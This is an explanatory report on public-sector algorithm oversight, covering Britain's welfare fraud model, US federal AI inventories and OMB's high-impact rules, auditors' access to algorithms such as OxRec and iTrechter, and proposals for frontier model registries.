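Many more people go through Targeted Case Review, in which staff check Universal Credit claims already in payment. Rules derived from data pick most of the cases. Staff reviewed 1.15 million claims between August 2022 and March 2025. In 2024–25, four in five of the people they reviewed were receiving the right amount. The 20 per cent error rate was lower than the 24 per cent in the random sample that the department uses for its statistics, but the department warns against comparing the two because the random sample counts errors as small as 10p.

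### The survey of 2024 and the inquiry of 2025

The National Audit Office also surveyed AI use across government. Its *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) reports that 37 per cent of the bodies that replied had deployed AI, in 74 uses altogether, and another 37 per cent were testing or planning it. By then the government had published only a handful of transparency records, though not all 74 uses would have needed one. The government's draft strategy for adopting AI did not settle who was responsible, how to pay for it or how to measure progress, according to the audit office's *Government encouraged to tackle barriers to realising the benefits of AI*.

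The Public Accounts Committee opened an inquiry that autumn and reported on 26 March 2025, according to the timeline in its *Use of AI in Government* (2024). The committee warned that the scale of the task was worrying and that government data were often not good enough for AI (Envirotec, *Significant challenges obstruct plans to use AI to support the public sector*, 2025). The government first replied formally in June, in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025), and again in September.

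By December 2025 the Treasury and the Government Digital Service were jointly monitoring departments' budgets and could step in if a department diverted money meant for replacing old IT, according to PublicTechnology's *GDS and Treasury monitor departments to prevent diversion of funding* (2025). Other work was delayed, and in May 2026 Emran Mian, the science department's most senior official, gave the committee later dates for five recommendations, blaming limited resources and reorganisation, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026).

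| What the committee wanted | Position |
|---|---|
| Track money for replacing old IT, and act if departments divert it | Monitoring under way, December 2025 |
| Measure how much outdated technology remains | Postponed to autumn 2026 |
| A framework for buying AI | Postponed to September 2026 |
| Digital leaders in senior positions | Postponed to December 2026 |

These recommendations concern the conditions for using AI, so even full compliance would not by itself change a particular algorithm. Better data systems could still help with bias tests, since scattered data had limited the welfare department's own tests. In a later report on fraud and data analytics, the committee asked the science department to do more to ensure that transparency records cover all relevant uses of machine learning, according to Computer Weekly.

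### What moved the department

Parliament, drawing on material from the auditors and campaigners, was probably decisive in getting the department to publish. The department had promised to publish its results, then withheld them. It had a finished analysis in February 2024, so its own schedule does not explain why the public had to wait until July 2025. The private briefing came after the committee had specifically asked for the results, and the department wrote to the committee the day after it published the 2025 analysis.

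The auditors had made the model public when information requests were failing, and in 2023 they had worked out what the department should publish. But the department did not publish it on their recommendation alone. The 2024 information request probably helped, because once a campaign group had the analysis, it was harder to argue that MPs could not see it.

The effect on the model is much smaller. The only change the department promised in response to its fairness results was retraining, which it presented as routine. The operational change most clearly linked to the auditors and the committee is the model's introduction, since the department tried it out because MPs wanted less fraud in advances. The auditors still judge the department mainly by how much money it loses to fraud and error. None of the six recommendations they made in October 2025 was about bias, although they had already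 reported that the model over-selected older people and non-UK nationals. One recommendation was to build on the department's use of data analytics.

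## The US federal inventory and the Government Accountability Office

The law requires US federal agencies to list their uses of AI, and since April 2026 the White House has required them to stop any sensitive use for which they cannot document certain safeguards. Neither the Dutch nor the British government has tied such a rule to its register. The British welfare department, for example, could keep its fraud model running however late it published its bias tests.

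### A legal duty to publish

President Trump ordered agencies to list their AI uses in December 2020, and Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets the details. Its current rules, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), require every agency except the Defense Department and the intelligence services to update its list at least once a year, send it to OMB and post a public version. Each entry describes one "use case", so two offices that use the same product may list it separately. OMB's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, so the Dutch programs that calculate state pensions and housing benefit would not need an entry.

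The legal duty has not ensured that every agency publishes an inventory. The Small Business Administration published none from 2021 to 2024 and its first in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. In 2024 it had an internal list of 21 uses. By March 2025 officials had decommissioned, paused or never deployed each of them, FedScoop reported. They said the pause gave them time to check the uses against new executive orders and take account of new managers' priorities. The agency therefore made these decisions before it had published an entry for any of the uses.

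### The auditors' review of December 2023

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the federal government for Congress. Its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined the inventories that 23 large civilian agencies had compiled for fiscal year 2022. Twenty agencies reported about 1,200 uses of AI, and three reported none. GAO found that only about 200 of these uses were in operation and that the stage of another 346 was unknown.

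Five of the 20 inventories contained complete information on every use. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data, including empty fields, duplicates and wrong listings (Washington Technology, *Agencies have over 1,200 AI uses planned or in operation, watchdog finds*, 2023). Two agencies had listed software that they later decided was not AI. GAO compared the entries with the government's instructions for writing them. It did not assess how well agencies controlled the systems, unlike the Netherlands Court of Audit, which had tested nine algorithms the year before.

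GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Fifteen asked an agency to correct its inventory. Ten asked for a plan to either retire each AI application or bring it into line with the principles in the 2020 order. Four concerned agencies' powers to regulate AI in the private sector, and the remaining six were for offices with government-wide roles. The table gives the status GAO had on record in April 2026.

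| Agency | Recommendations | Implemented | Latest note on correcting the inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget | 2 | 1 | No such recommendation |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | 1 | 0 | No such recommendation |
| Office of Personnel Management | 4 | 2 | No such recommendation |
| Education | 1 | 0 | No such recommendation |
| Agriculture | 2 | 0 | Promised by December 2024 |
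| Commerce | 2 | 0 | Promised by September 2024 |
| Energy | 1 | 0 | Promised by December 2024 |
| Health and Human Services | 2 | 0 | No news from the department |
| Homeland Security | 3 | 0 | Sent its 2023 inventory, but gaps remained |
| Interior | 3 | 0 | Promised by December 2024 |
| Labor | 1 | 0 | No news from the department |
| State | 1 | 0 | Planned, without a date |
| Transportation | 2 | 1 | Sent an inventory based on an earlier year's instructions |
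| Treasury | 2 | 0 | Waiting for new instructions from OMB |
| Veterans Affairs | 1 | 0 | Sent its 2023 inventory, but required information was missing |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 2 | 0 | Reported an update but did not send the inventory |
| General Services Administration | 2 | 0 | Promised by November 2024 |
| NASA | 2 | 0 | Promised by December 2024 |
| Agency for International Development | 1 | 0 | Promised by January 2025 |

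GAO had recorded four of the 35 recommendations as implemented. None of the four concerned an inventory, and none was among the ten that asked agencies to fix or retire their AI applications, the recommendations most likely to change an algorithm in operation.

Agencies had met all four recommendations with documents. The personnel office met two with a single memorandum about programmes that let staff work temporarily in other agencies. The transportation department sent OMB its plans for regulating AI. OMB had disagreed with the recommendation to publish a roadmap for its AI policy, arguing that an executive order President Biden signed in October 2023 had superseded it. GAO decided that the order met the recommendation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but GAO still counted the recommendation as implemented.

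GAO was stricter about the inventories because it checked their contents. It found gaps in the new lists from Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and it did not accept the Environmental Protection Agency's statement that it had updated its own. A recommendation can therefore stay open even after an agency has acted on it. OMB also rewrote its instructions between releases, so an agency could correct an old inventory and still not meet the new requirements.

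GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) reports that agencies across the government had implemented 77 per cent of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier, and that OMB had implemented 50 per cent of those made to it. For the AI recommendations, the figure was four out of 35, or 11 per cent. The comparison is unfair to the agencies, because the AI recommendations were less than two and a half years old in April 2026 and the newest status note dated from August 2024. Some agencies may have corrected their inventories since then, though Veterans Affairs had not by September 2025, when GAO testified before Congress. But correcting a list should not take five years, and all seven agencies that gave a date had promised to finish by January 2025.

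GAO has since followed up with individual agencies. In 2024 it recommended that the Department of Homeland Security verify the accuracy of its inventory entries, because the department had not checked whether the uses it listed were AI. The department agreed with the recommendation.

### What the "high-impact" label requires

Under the 2025 rules, which replaced a similar memo from the Biden administration, a use of AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, even if a human makes the final decision. OMB presumes 15 categories of use to be high-impact, including forecasting crime, estimating whether someone will reoffend and detecting benefit fraud. The Dutch police's CAS, the probation service's OxRec and the British advances model would probably each have fallen into one of these categories.

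An agency has to do seven things for every high-impact use:

- test it before deployment
- write an impact assessment
- monitor its performance and any harm
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- offer human review and an appeal, when appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback

Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. OMB gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to comply. After that, an agency had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply.

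The rules also let an agency avoid some or all of these duties. An official who decides that a use in a presumed category isn't high-impact must explain the decision in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. That officer can waive a safeguard that would increase risks overall or get in the way of critical operations, but must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary. Pilots limited in scale and duration are exempt.

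The agency makes all these decisions itself. The chief AI officer who grants waivers must also promote AI, under a memo that urges agencies to adopt it faster. OMB can ask to see the paperwork, but its rules give members of the public no rights.

### Three releases compared

*Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, November 2026) is the most detailed study of the inventory. It compares the government-wide releases for 2023, 2024 and 2025, which contain 710, 2,133 and 3,611 entries. OMB changed the form between releases, from 10 fields to 62 and then to 36.

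The researchers first had to work out which entries described the same use. The 2024 file has no identification numbers, and 704 entries in the 2025 file have none. The researchers linked entries with the same number or title. For the rest, a program scored every pair on the similarity of their titles, descriptions and offices, and proposed the best overall set of matches. One researcher then reviewed the likely pairs by hand, because true and false matches could have similar scores. "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" were the same tool and scored 0.51, while two unrelated assessment tools scored 0.48.

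The researchers found 1,332 matches between 2024 and 2025 but could follow only 150 uses through all three years. About 800 entries from 2024 have no known successor. Agencies may have retired those uses, renamed them or merged them with others, and readers cannot tell which.

#### The 44 uses that lost their label

In 2024 agencies classified 272 of the matched uses as affecting rights or safety. In 2025 they labelled 228 of these "high-impact", 16 "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact" and 28 "not high-impact". The last two groups, 44 uses or about one in six, no longer had to report on safeguards.

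OMB's form required a reason only for uses in the "presumed" category. Agencies gave no reason for 18 of the 28 uses that they moved to the lowest category. When they had to give a reason, it was often boilerplate. The justice department used the same sentence, a paraphrase of OMB's definition, for all 32 of its uses in the "presumed" category. One of these was LexisNexis Accurint, and the department's description of its outputs was unchanged from the year before.

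Some of these decisions may be right. Agencies kept five-sixths of the sensitive uses under the new label, so they did not relabel them all to escape the rules. But some decisions seem inconsistent. The Justice Department listed PATTERN, which scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, twice in 2025. Its Office of Justice Programs classified the tool as high-impact, but its Bureau of Prisons did not.

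#### Answers that came and went

The 2025 release has far fewer blank answers than the one before, but much of the drop came from one department. Das and colleagues examined four questions that were required for the same uses in both years. The justice department supplied 89 per cent of the new answers, and Veterans Affairs accounted for 84 per cent of the answers that were dropped.

For example, agencies had to state whether a use involved personal data. The justice department left the question blank for every use in 2024 and answered it for every use in 2025. Veterans Affairs did almost the reverse, leaving it blank for all 159 of its matched uses in 2025. In 2024 it had also reported that its Care Assessment Needs Score, which it calculates for patients, used race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status. A year later that answer was blank too, though nothing suggests that the score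 had changed.

Agencies reported having established operator training for only 18.1 per cent of the high-impact uses already deployed. The same two departments strongly affect this figure, because the justice department answered "in progress" for all of its uses and Veterans Affairs left every answer blank. A blank does not prove that staff were untrained, so the real share was probably higher. The justice department's answer is more worrying, because it was already using these systems.

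Even agencies that had training didn't describe what operators learned about questioning a result. That matters because training can encourage staff to rely on a score, as it did at the Dutch probation service.

#### One entry, rewritten

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of Homeland Security, began using its Hurricane Score in February 2019. The software gave a score from one to five to people living in the community while their immigration cases were pending. A high score meant that the person might abscond. Officials acknowledged in the inventory that a wrong score could lead to requirements that were too strict or too lenient.

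| | 2024 release | 2025 release | Update of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible errors | False positives and bias | False positives only | |
| Demographic data | Included country of origin | Country of origin no longer listed | |
| Ways to contest a result | An established process | The law rules out an appeal | |
| Status | In use | In use | Retired |

Homeland Security did not explain any of these revisions. ICE may have removed country of origin from the calculation, an important change that critics of such scores often ask for, or officials may only have corrected the form without changing how the score worked. The new answer about appeals could mean that people had lost a way to challenge a score or that they had never had one.

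### What agencies did at the deadline

Shortly after 3 April 2026, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared their answers with the new inventories (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). Homeland Security published its update in July, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes how it differs from the January version.

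| Agency | Stopped or moved back | Relabelled | Still unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor | Every use that fell short, but gave no names or number | None reported | Nothing, by its own account |
| NASA | An unstated number | None reported | Monitoring and independent review for its one high-impact use |
| Veterans Affairs | Four uses retired or returned to pre-deployment | None reported | Nothing, by its own account |
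| State | One pilot retired | None reported | Information on appeals for two uses |
| Energy | None reported | Two Copilot tools, no longer high-impact | Unknown |
| Environmental Protection Agency | None reported | A records system, no longer high-impact | Some safeguards for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Homeland Security | Three high-impact uses retired, one returned to pilot | At least two lowered, one raised | Updated three months late |

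The departments of transportation, commerce, justice, and health and human services had not posted updates when the April article appeared. Waivers were very rare. The energy department had one, which excused a document search tool at Los Alamos from independent review. The department had labelled the tool "not high-impact", so the review was not required even without the waiver.

Some of the relabelling was sensible. Copilot is a general office assistant that few people would call a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. Homeland Security also lowered the classification of a visa database with a facial recognition search, explaining that officers did not rely mainly on its output. But it gave no reason for lowering the classification of a mobile identity tool for travellers, and it deleted what it had written about that tool's safeguards.

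Homeland Security made similar use of the exemption for pilots. ICE's licence plate reader had been in operation since September 2025, but by July 2026 the department had reclassified it as a pilot and deleted the safeguard answers, all of which had read "in progress". The exemption is meant for limited trials, so it does not obviously cover a tool that had already run for months.

In the same update, the department disclosed that ICE had been using a translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025. The department's January inventory had described the tool as not yet deployed. The new entry was more accurate, but it came a year after officials started relying on the tool.

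### Whether the deadline changed anything

The deadline is the clearest test so far of a register backed by consequences. The rule set a fixed date for many agencies at once and required them to change how they ran their systems, not just improve their register entries. Agencies stopped some uses around that date. The labour department gives the most direct evidence that the rule was the reason, because it told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet federal standards. But it did not name any of these uses, so outsiders cannot check how much it gave up.

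The other cases are less certain. Homeland Security retired a tool that screened job applicants' CVs for ICE, a Coast Guard system for spotting people in the water, and Hurricane Score. All three were high-impact, and ICE had started using the CV tool only in January 2026. The department gave no reason for retiring any of them. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies AI at the Brookings Institution, guessed that Hurricane Score had not helped officials as they intended. If so, having to write an impact assessment may have made them admit it, or they might have dropped the score anyway.

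Apart from the unnamed uses at Labor and NASA, FedScoop's two articles account for only nine high-impact uses that agencies retired or moved back to an earlier stage. The 2025 release contained about 227 deployed high-impact uses, though not all of the nine were in deployment. Agencies kept most of the rest, which is a good result if they put the safeguards in place. Veterans Affairs now reports on all the required safeguards for 90 such uses. If staff test and monitor these systems, the rule has changed how many more than those nine algorithms are run, but it has changed very little if they only filled in the form. No outside auditor has compared the department's answers with the systems.

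The rule was weakest where agencies missed the deadline. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, asked what had happened between April and July to the Homeland Security uses that had no safeguards on record. Under OMB's rules, those uses should have stopped on 3 April. FedScoop reported no action by OMB against any agency that was late. GAO could not have enforced the rule, since it can only make recommendations.

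Tying consequences to a label also gives agencies a reason to choose a different label. The Netherlands Court of Audit had warned of the same incentive under the EU's AI Act. Even an official acting in good faith can easily meet a deadline by choosing a different label for a borderline case whose impact assessment is unfinished. Agencies also have to explain the least on OMB's form when they choose the label that brings the least scrutiny.

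The public list helped reporters and researchers see all this. They compared versions, noticed that NASA's assurances did not match its entry, and found safeguard answers missing at Homeland Security. Few outsiders have used the Dutch or British registers this way. But the reporters and researchers could do it only because they had older versions to compare, and they still could not tell a withdrawn system from a renamed one. Das and colleagues recommend permanent identification numbers, a public history of every entry, and a stated reason whenever an agency moves a use into or out of the high-impact category. Readers would then be able to see, after the next deadline, how many uses agencies had stopped because they could not make them safe and how many they had only reclassified.

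## What the auditors were allowed to see

The problems an audit can find depend on whom the auditors may question and what they may read, open or run. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the US inventories in 2023, its auditors compared agencies' lists with the instructions for writing them. They did not look inside any system, so they could not have found an error like the swapped formulas in OxRec, the Dutch probation service's reoffending score. Dutch inspectors found that error in 2025 by reading OxRec's program code and recalculating its results.

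### Four levels of access

Access to staff is the least demanding kind. Auditors interview staff or send out a questionnaire, and learn which algorithms an agency thinks it has, who is responsible for each one and how the results are used. Some problems can be found only this way. For example, probation workers told the inspectors that OxRec could settle a case when they were in doubt, which the code could not have shown. But interviews and questionnaires won't reveal faults the agency doesn't know about.

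With access to documents, auditors can check whether the agency has assessed the privacy risks, signed a proper contract with its supplier and tested the algorithm. They can also see which data the algorithm uses and whether the law allows that use. This is how auditors usually find missing safeguards and unsupported claims by agencies. But the documents describe only how the algorithm is supposed to work.

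Auditors who can open the code and data can compare the program with its specification. They can also use the version history to find when a mistake first appeared, and check the records for gaps or distortions.

At the deepest level of access, auditors run the algorithm on test cases, or rebuild it from its description and compare the results with the original's. This is especially useful for machine learning, because a model's code describes how it was trained, while what it learned is spread over a large set of numbers. To find out whether a model scores women higher than otherwise identical men, auditors usually have to run it on test cases.

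An example with invented figures shows the OxRec fault at each of these levels. A tool gives each person points. Its specification has two formulas for turning points into a chance of reoffending, 2 per cent per point for people in detention and 1 per cent per point for everyone else. A programmer applies each formula to the wrong group.

| Person | Points | Chance according to the specification | Chance according to the software |
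|---|---|---|---|
| In detention | 20 | 40% | 20% |
| Not in detention | 20 | 20% | 40% |

Staff interviewed about the tool will correctly explain that it has two formulas, and the specification is also correct, so neither would reveal the fault. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, counts reading "pseudocode", a plain-English description of what the code does, as a form of code audit. An auditor who read only the pseudocode would also miss the fault if it was written from the specification.

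In its 2022 audit of nine algorithms, the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) found that agencies processing large volumes of data often took a lack of error messages as a guarantee that an algorithm worked.

An auditor who reads the code can spot the line that sends detained people to the wrong formula. An auditor who runs the tool can enter the same answers for two people, one detained and one not, and see that the wrong person gets the higher risk. Comparing averages would not reveal the fault, because the two people's average risk is 30 per cent with or without it.

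Testers of the real OxRec could also have missed the fault if they had tried only people with less than six months in detention, because a second mistake cancelled out the swap in those cases. Auditors who run a tool therefore need its specification or code to know which cases to try.

Under the Dutch Court's framework, auditors ask which checks an agency uses to compare an algorithm's inputs with its outputs. If the probation service had no such check for OxRec, the auditors could have reported that from documents alone, even without knowing what a check would have found.

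### What the law entitles them to

State auditors have a right of access that most outsiders lack. Public bodies rarely share information about their decision-making algorithms, even under freedom of information laws, according to *Access Denied* (2025), a study of the data auditors need to test algorithms. EU law gives approved researchers a right to data from large online platforms, which can include source code and training data, but they usually have no comparable right to data from a welfare office.

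In the Netherlands, the Government Accounts Act of 2016 lets the Court of Audit examine the records, documents and other data carriers of every ministry. Its powers also cover arm's-length bodies that carry out a legal task, such as the police and the Social Insurance Bank. Four of the nine algorithms in its 2022 audit belonged to such bodies. The court has no general power over municipalities, so city audit offices were responsible for auditing the welfare scores of Rotterdam and Amsterdam.

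Britain's National Audit Act 1983 gives the head of the National Audit Office a right to the documents the office reasonably needs to examine whether a department uses its money well. The people who hold those documents must also explain them if asked. The auditors may not question the merits of a policy's objectives. They can ask whether the welfare department's fraud model saves money, but not whether the department should be pursuing this kind of fraud. When they audit a department's accounts, a 2003 order also lets them see documents that contractors hold. The office does not audit individual police forces, so a local police tool such as the domestic abuse score DARAT is outside its remit.

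GAO has a right to the records of US federal agencies and can sue an agency that refuses to provide them. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed its suit for the records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, ruling that GAO had no standing. Congress confirmed GAO's right to sue in 2017. There are exceptions for foreign intelligence, and the president or the director of the White House budget office can block a suit over some law enforcement and internal policy records by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's work. GAO can also inspect many contractors' records about their federal contracts.

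All three laws cover records, documents and explanations, but do not mention running a model on invented cases. Auditors probably need the agency's cooperation to do that. Legal powers help only if the agency has the evidence. In its first audit of algorithms, in 2021, the Dutch Court could not check one algorithm for fairness because the agency, to comply with privacy law, had not stored the data.

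### How far each audit got

The table groups ten audits and inspections by the deepest access the examiners had. It leaves out Amsterdam's 2023 audit, which mainly concerned the city's rules for algorithms.

| Examination | Deepest access | What the examiners did not see | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2023, US inventories | Agencies' own lists | How any system worked | They checked only the lists |
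| NAO, 2024, AI survey | Questionnaire | How individual systems worked | They asked about AI use across government |
| Netherlands Court of Audit, 2024, AI survey | Questionnaire | The risk assessments that agencies reported | They relied on the answers |
| Netherlands Court of Audit, 2021, three algorithms | Documents and analysis of the algorithms | IT controls for two; stored data for one | Outside managers ran the two; the agency had not kept the data |
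| Rotterdam's audit office, 2021, welfare score | Documents | Whether the score was biased in practice | They judged the risk from the inputs |
| Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022, nine algorithms | Documents and a look at the models | The inputs of the passport photo checker; suppliers' IT controls | Agencies lacked clear agreements with suppliers |
| NAO, from 2022, benefit advances model | Documents, including the department's test results | Bias against most legally protected groups | The department had too little data |
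| Netherlands Court of Audit, 2026, police tool iTrechter | Documents, including search profiles | Proof of some security measures; how the cameras worked | Outdated software; the cameras were outside the audit |
| Swedish social insurance inspectorate, 2018, benefit fraud score | Data on real cases | How the score treated later applicants | The data covered a limited period |
| Dutch justice inspectorate, 2025, OxRec | Code, version history and a recalculation | Whether the errors changed any advice or sentence | Nobody can reconstruct what staff would have advised without the score |

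None of these examiners reported that an agency had simply refused them access. More often, the agency did not have the information itself. In 2022, the Dutch Court looked at the models for most of the nine algorithms and could explain in outline how they worked. The passport photo checker was the exception, because the identity data office itself could not see inside its supplier's software.

#### iTrechter's missing evidence

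The Court met a different obstacle with iTrechter, which searches sensor data such as number-plate records for patterns of criminal behaviour. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee asked whether the police had explained why they could not give insight into the tool's security. The Court replied, in a document published by the Tweede Kamer, that parts of the software and its underlying components were outdated, so the police could not always show that they had applied common security principles.

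The Court did not say which principles it meant. Judging by its framework, auditors check whether an organisation keeps logs that can show who changed an algorithm, withdraws access rights when someone leaves, and has administrators use a separate user name for their ordinary work. Old software may not record such things. The police may have followed good practice without being able to prove it, or someone may have had access who should not have. Without the records, neither the Court nor the police can tell which is the case.

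Other systems at the justice ministry and its organisations also lack accreditation, a formal approval of their security. In July 2025, only 12 per cent of those the ministry considered high-risk had it. The Court did not investigate this backlog further because the minister had reported progress. It also told the committee that it had not examined whether the cameras' technical operation complied with privacy law, because it had audited only how the police controlled iTrechter's risks. The audit could therefore have missed a fault in the readings fed into the tool.

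### The guides that auditors wrote for themselves

Audit offices had few methods for this work when they began. *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* (Meijer-van Leijsen, Verhulst and colleagues) describes how the Netherlands Court of Audit built its 2021 framework. Lawyers, IT specialists and data scientists meant different things by "bias" and even by "algorithm", so the Court brought them together to agree on terms. The questions about the model and its data were the hardest to write, because most innovation in algorithms happens in those two areas.

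The finished framework has eight questions on governance, 24 on the model and its data, 15 on privacy and a set on IT controls. Some require technical knowledge. For example, auditors ask whether developers kept the data used to train a model separate from the data used to test it. A model tested on cases it learned from will look more accurate than it is.

For the 2022 audit, the Court asked each agency to explain how it limited each risk and to supply documents as proof. At least two auditors judged the answers. The agency could then comment and send more documents, and the whole team discussed the final judgements to keep them consistent across the nine algorithms. If a safeguard did not work, the auditors rated the remaining risk as high unless the context or another safeguard reduced it. Because the agencies had to prove that they limited the risks, the Court could audit nine very different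 systems mainly from documents. This method also favours agencies that write things down, as the justice minister pointed out when defending the police.

#### The joint white paper

Auditors from Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote a joint white paper on auditing machine learning in 2020 and updated it in 2023. It was the first internationally agreed guide of its kind, according to *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the German audit office (Bundesrechnungshof). The guide lists risks and suggested audit steps, and a separate tool lets auditors assemble a questionnaire for a particular audit.

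Some of the steps need much deeper access than a questionnaire. In *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, Beckstrom, the chief data scientist of the Norwegian audit office's innovation lab, suggests that auditors train and test other models and compare them with the one the agency chose, for which they would need the agency's data. Beckstrom also wants agencies to document a model well enough for someone else to reproduce it. Auditors who rebuilt the model could then check whether the agency's software does what the documents describe.

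The Norwegian office then combined the white paper with the Dutch framework for its own audit, published in the parliamentary year 2023–24. Under Riksrevisjonen's *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, auditors rate an agency low, medium or high on each requirement, convert these ratings to 0, 0.5 or 1, and calculate a percentage for each principle, such as privacy or equal treatment. Nine high ratings and one low one give 90 per cent. Under the Dutch test, one high risk on a main element is enough to fail. The Norwegian percentage better describes an agency's general level of effort, but a good average can hide one serious gap. The Norwegian auditors do not treat the percentage as a verdict, because a low rating may be good enough where a requirement matters little.

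They are also more explicit about fairness, and reject the idea that a system is fair just because it doesn't use protected characteristics, since other inputs can stand in for them. One alternative they describe is to run the model twice for the same person, changing only one characteristic, such as gender. Reporters had already used this method on Rotterdam's welfare score. The Dutch Court had reported in 2022 that six of the nine organisations used no variables that encourage discrimination, such as nationality, but it did not treat this as proof that their algorithms were fair.

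#### Skills and time

Whether auditors need to be programmers depends on how closely they want to examine a system. Beckstrom thinks much of an AI audit resembles an audit of any other project. Auditors can ask whether the agency had a clear goal, or whether anyone can maintain the model once the consultants leave. The British auditors at the NAO were more demanding. They wrote in *How to audit artificial intelligence models* that auditors need to understand common programming languages and how models are built, and to know the basics of cloud computing, because machine learning often runs on other companies' servers. At the time, they had not come across many machine learning models in their own audits. Meijer-van Leijsen and colleagues recommend mixed teams that divide up the work.

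Such specialists are scarce. The OECD's May 2026 paper *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit* lists limited in-house technical expertise among the main obstacles audit offices face in using AI themselves. They would probably need many of the same specialists to inspect other agencies' algorithms.

With limited time and a fixed staff, an audit office must also choose between examining many systems superficially and a few thoroughly. The Dutch Court of Audit covered 433 AI systems in its 2024 survey and nine algorithms in its 2022 audit. The justice inspectorate spent about ten months on the probation service's algorithms, mainly OxRec and three tools for sexual offences.

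In a broad joint audit published on 30 March 2026, twelve European audit offices examined how well prepared their governments were to introduce AI. The Israeli audit office coordinated the work (SAI Israel, 2026). Auditors can judge a government's preparedness largely from laws, strategies and interviews, but an agency that wants to know whether its own fraud score works needs a different kind of audit.

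### Whether deeper access led to more change

Limited access prevents some audits and weakens the effect of others, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, a summary of the *Access Denied* study. Of the ten examinations in the table, only those with the least and the most access support this. Neither auditors nor agencies have linked a change in any particular algorithm to the two surveys or to GAO's review of the inventories. The one inspection that included the code led the probation service to repair OxRec and then pause it. The comparison is a little unfair to the surveys, because they did not identify repairs for any particular agency.

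Between these extremes, more access did not reliably lead to more change. Rotterdam acted quickly on an audit based on documents, while the Swedish agency resisted one based on real cases. The British welfare department could test its advances model far more thoroughly than the auditors could, but promised only to retrain it.

The passport photo checker is the clearest exception. The auditors could not find out how the software judged a photo, but their report led the identity data office to take more control over its supplier. If the auditors had obtained that information directly from the supplier, the office could have remained as dependent on the supplier as before.

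Access seems to help auditors most with questions of fact, such as whether OxRec's software followed its specification. It cannot settle disputes about fairness, such as the one over OxRec's neighbourhood score, or determine which privacy law applied to the police's crime prediction system.

In at least one case, deeper access could have settled a factual dispute. The Dutch justice ministry told parliament that its search tool for foreign nationals contained no data that could lead to bias. Auditors could have tested this claim by entering invented people with names from several languages, adding the same number of spelling mistakes to each name, and counting how often the tool found the right record, but the Court reported no such test.

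Ten cases are too few to separate the effect of access from other factors, particularly since auditors read the code in only one. OxRec had also drawn public criticism since 2020, so some of the pressure to stop it would have existed even with a less thorough inspection.

The Court published its findings on iTrechter only in May 2026, so it is too early to use the case as evidence for or against audits changing how algorithms are run. If the police replace the software as planned, the new system could keep the security records that the old one lacks. The Court could then check in a later audit whether the police had controlled access to the new system.

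## Registries of frontier models: laws, proposals and what the government record implies

State auditors have a right to read government records, but generally not the records of the private companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Several governments now make these companies report on their models. Some researchers want the reports to go into a frontier model registry, an official list, public or confidential, on which developers must enter these models. Most of the laws are too new to show whether they change how companies build or run a model. Algorithm registers and state audits have existed longer, and their record gives some idea of what such a registry could achieve.

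### The case for a registry

In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly argued that governments knew only what companies chose to disclose about the models behind products such as ChatGPT. They noted that securities brokers and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens already have to register, and thought AI developers should too.

One proposal called for a national registry of models slightly more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Developers would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model itself. Governments would make it illegal to offer or use an unregistered model. A developer that gave inadequate or deceptive information would at least lose its registration, which would in effect take the model off the market.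 Officials could use the entries to enforce existing laws, such as export controls and bans on biological weapons, and would learn enough to write better rules. Companies that avoided registering would draw closer scrutiny.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea into a detailed design. Hadfield is one of its four authors, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it, so it is not independent support for the first proposal. Under the design, developers would supply the following information.

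| Information | What officials could do with it |
|---|---|
| Legal name, contacts, and whether the model is on the market | Find the responsible company after an incident |
| Size, computing power and training data | Estimate how capable the model is and which rules apply to it |
| Which parts of the model the developer has released openly | Set stricter rules for models that nobody can recall |
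| Security measures | Judge how easily someone could steal the model |
| Test results, main functions and other known uses | Spot dangerous abilities |
| Monitoring after release | Learn what would prompt the developer to act or to alert the government |

A model would qualify if its training used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations or 10¹⁴ tokens (fragments of words), or if it used at least 10¹² parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at any one time. For models trained mainly on data about a dangerous field, such as biological weapons or cyber-attacks, the threshold would be only 10²³ operations. McKernon and colleagues chose these example figures to exclude every model released before 2024. They would have preferred to test directly for dangerous abilities, but thought the available tests were not good enough.

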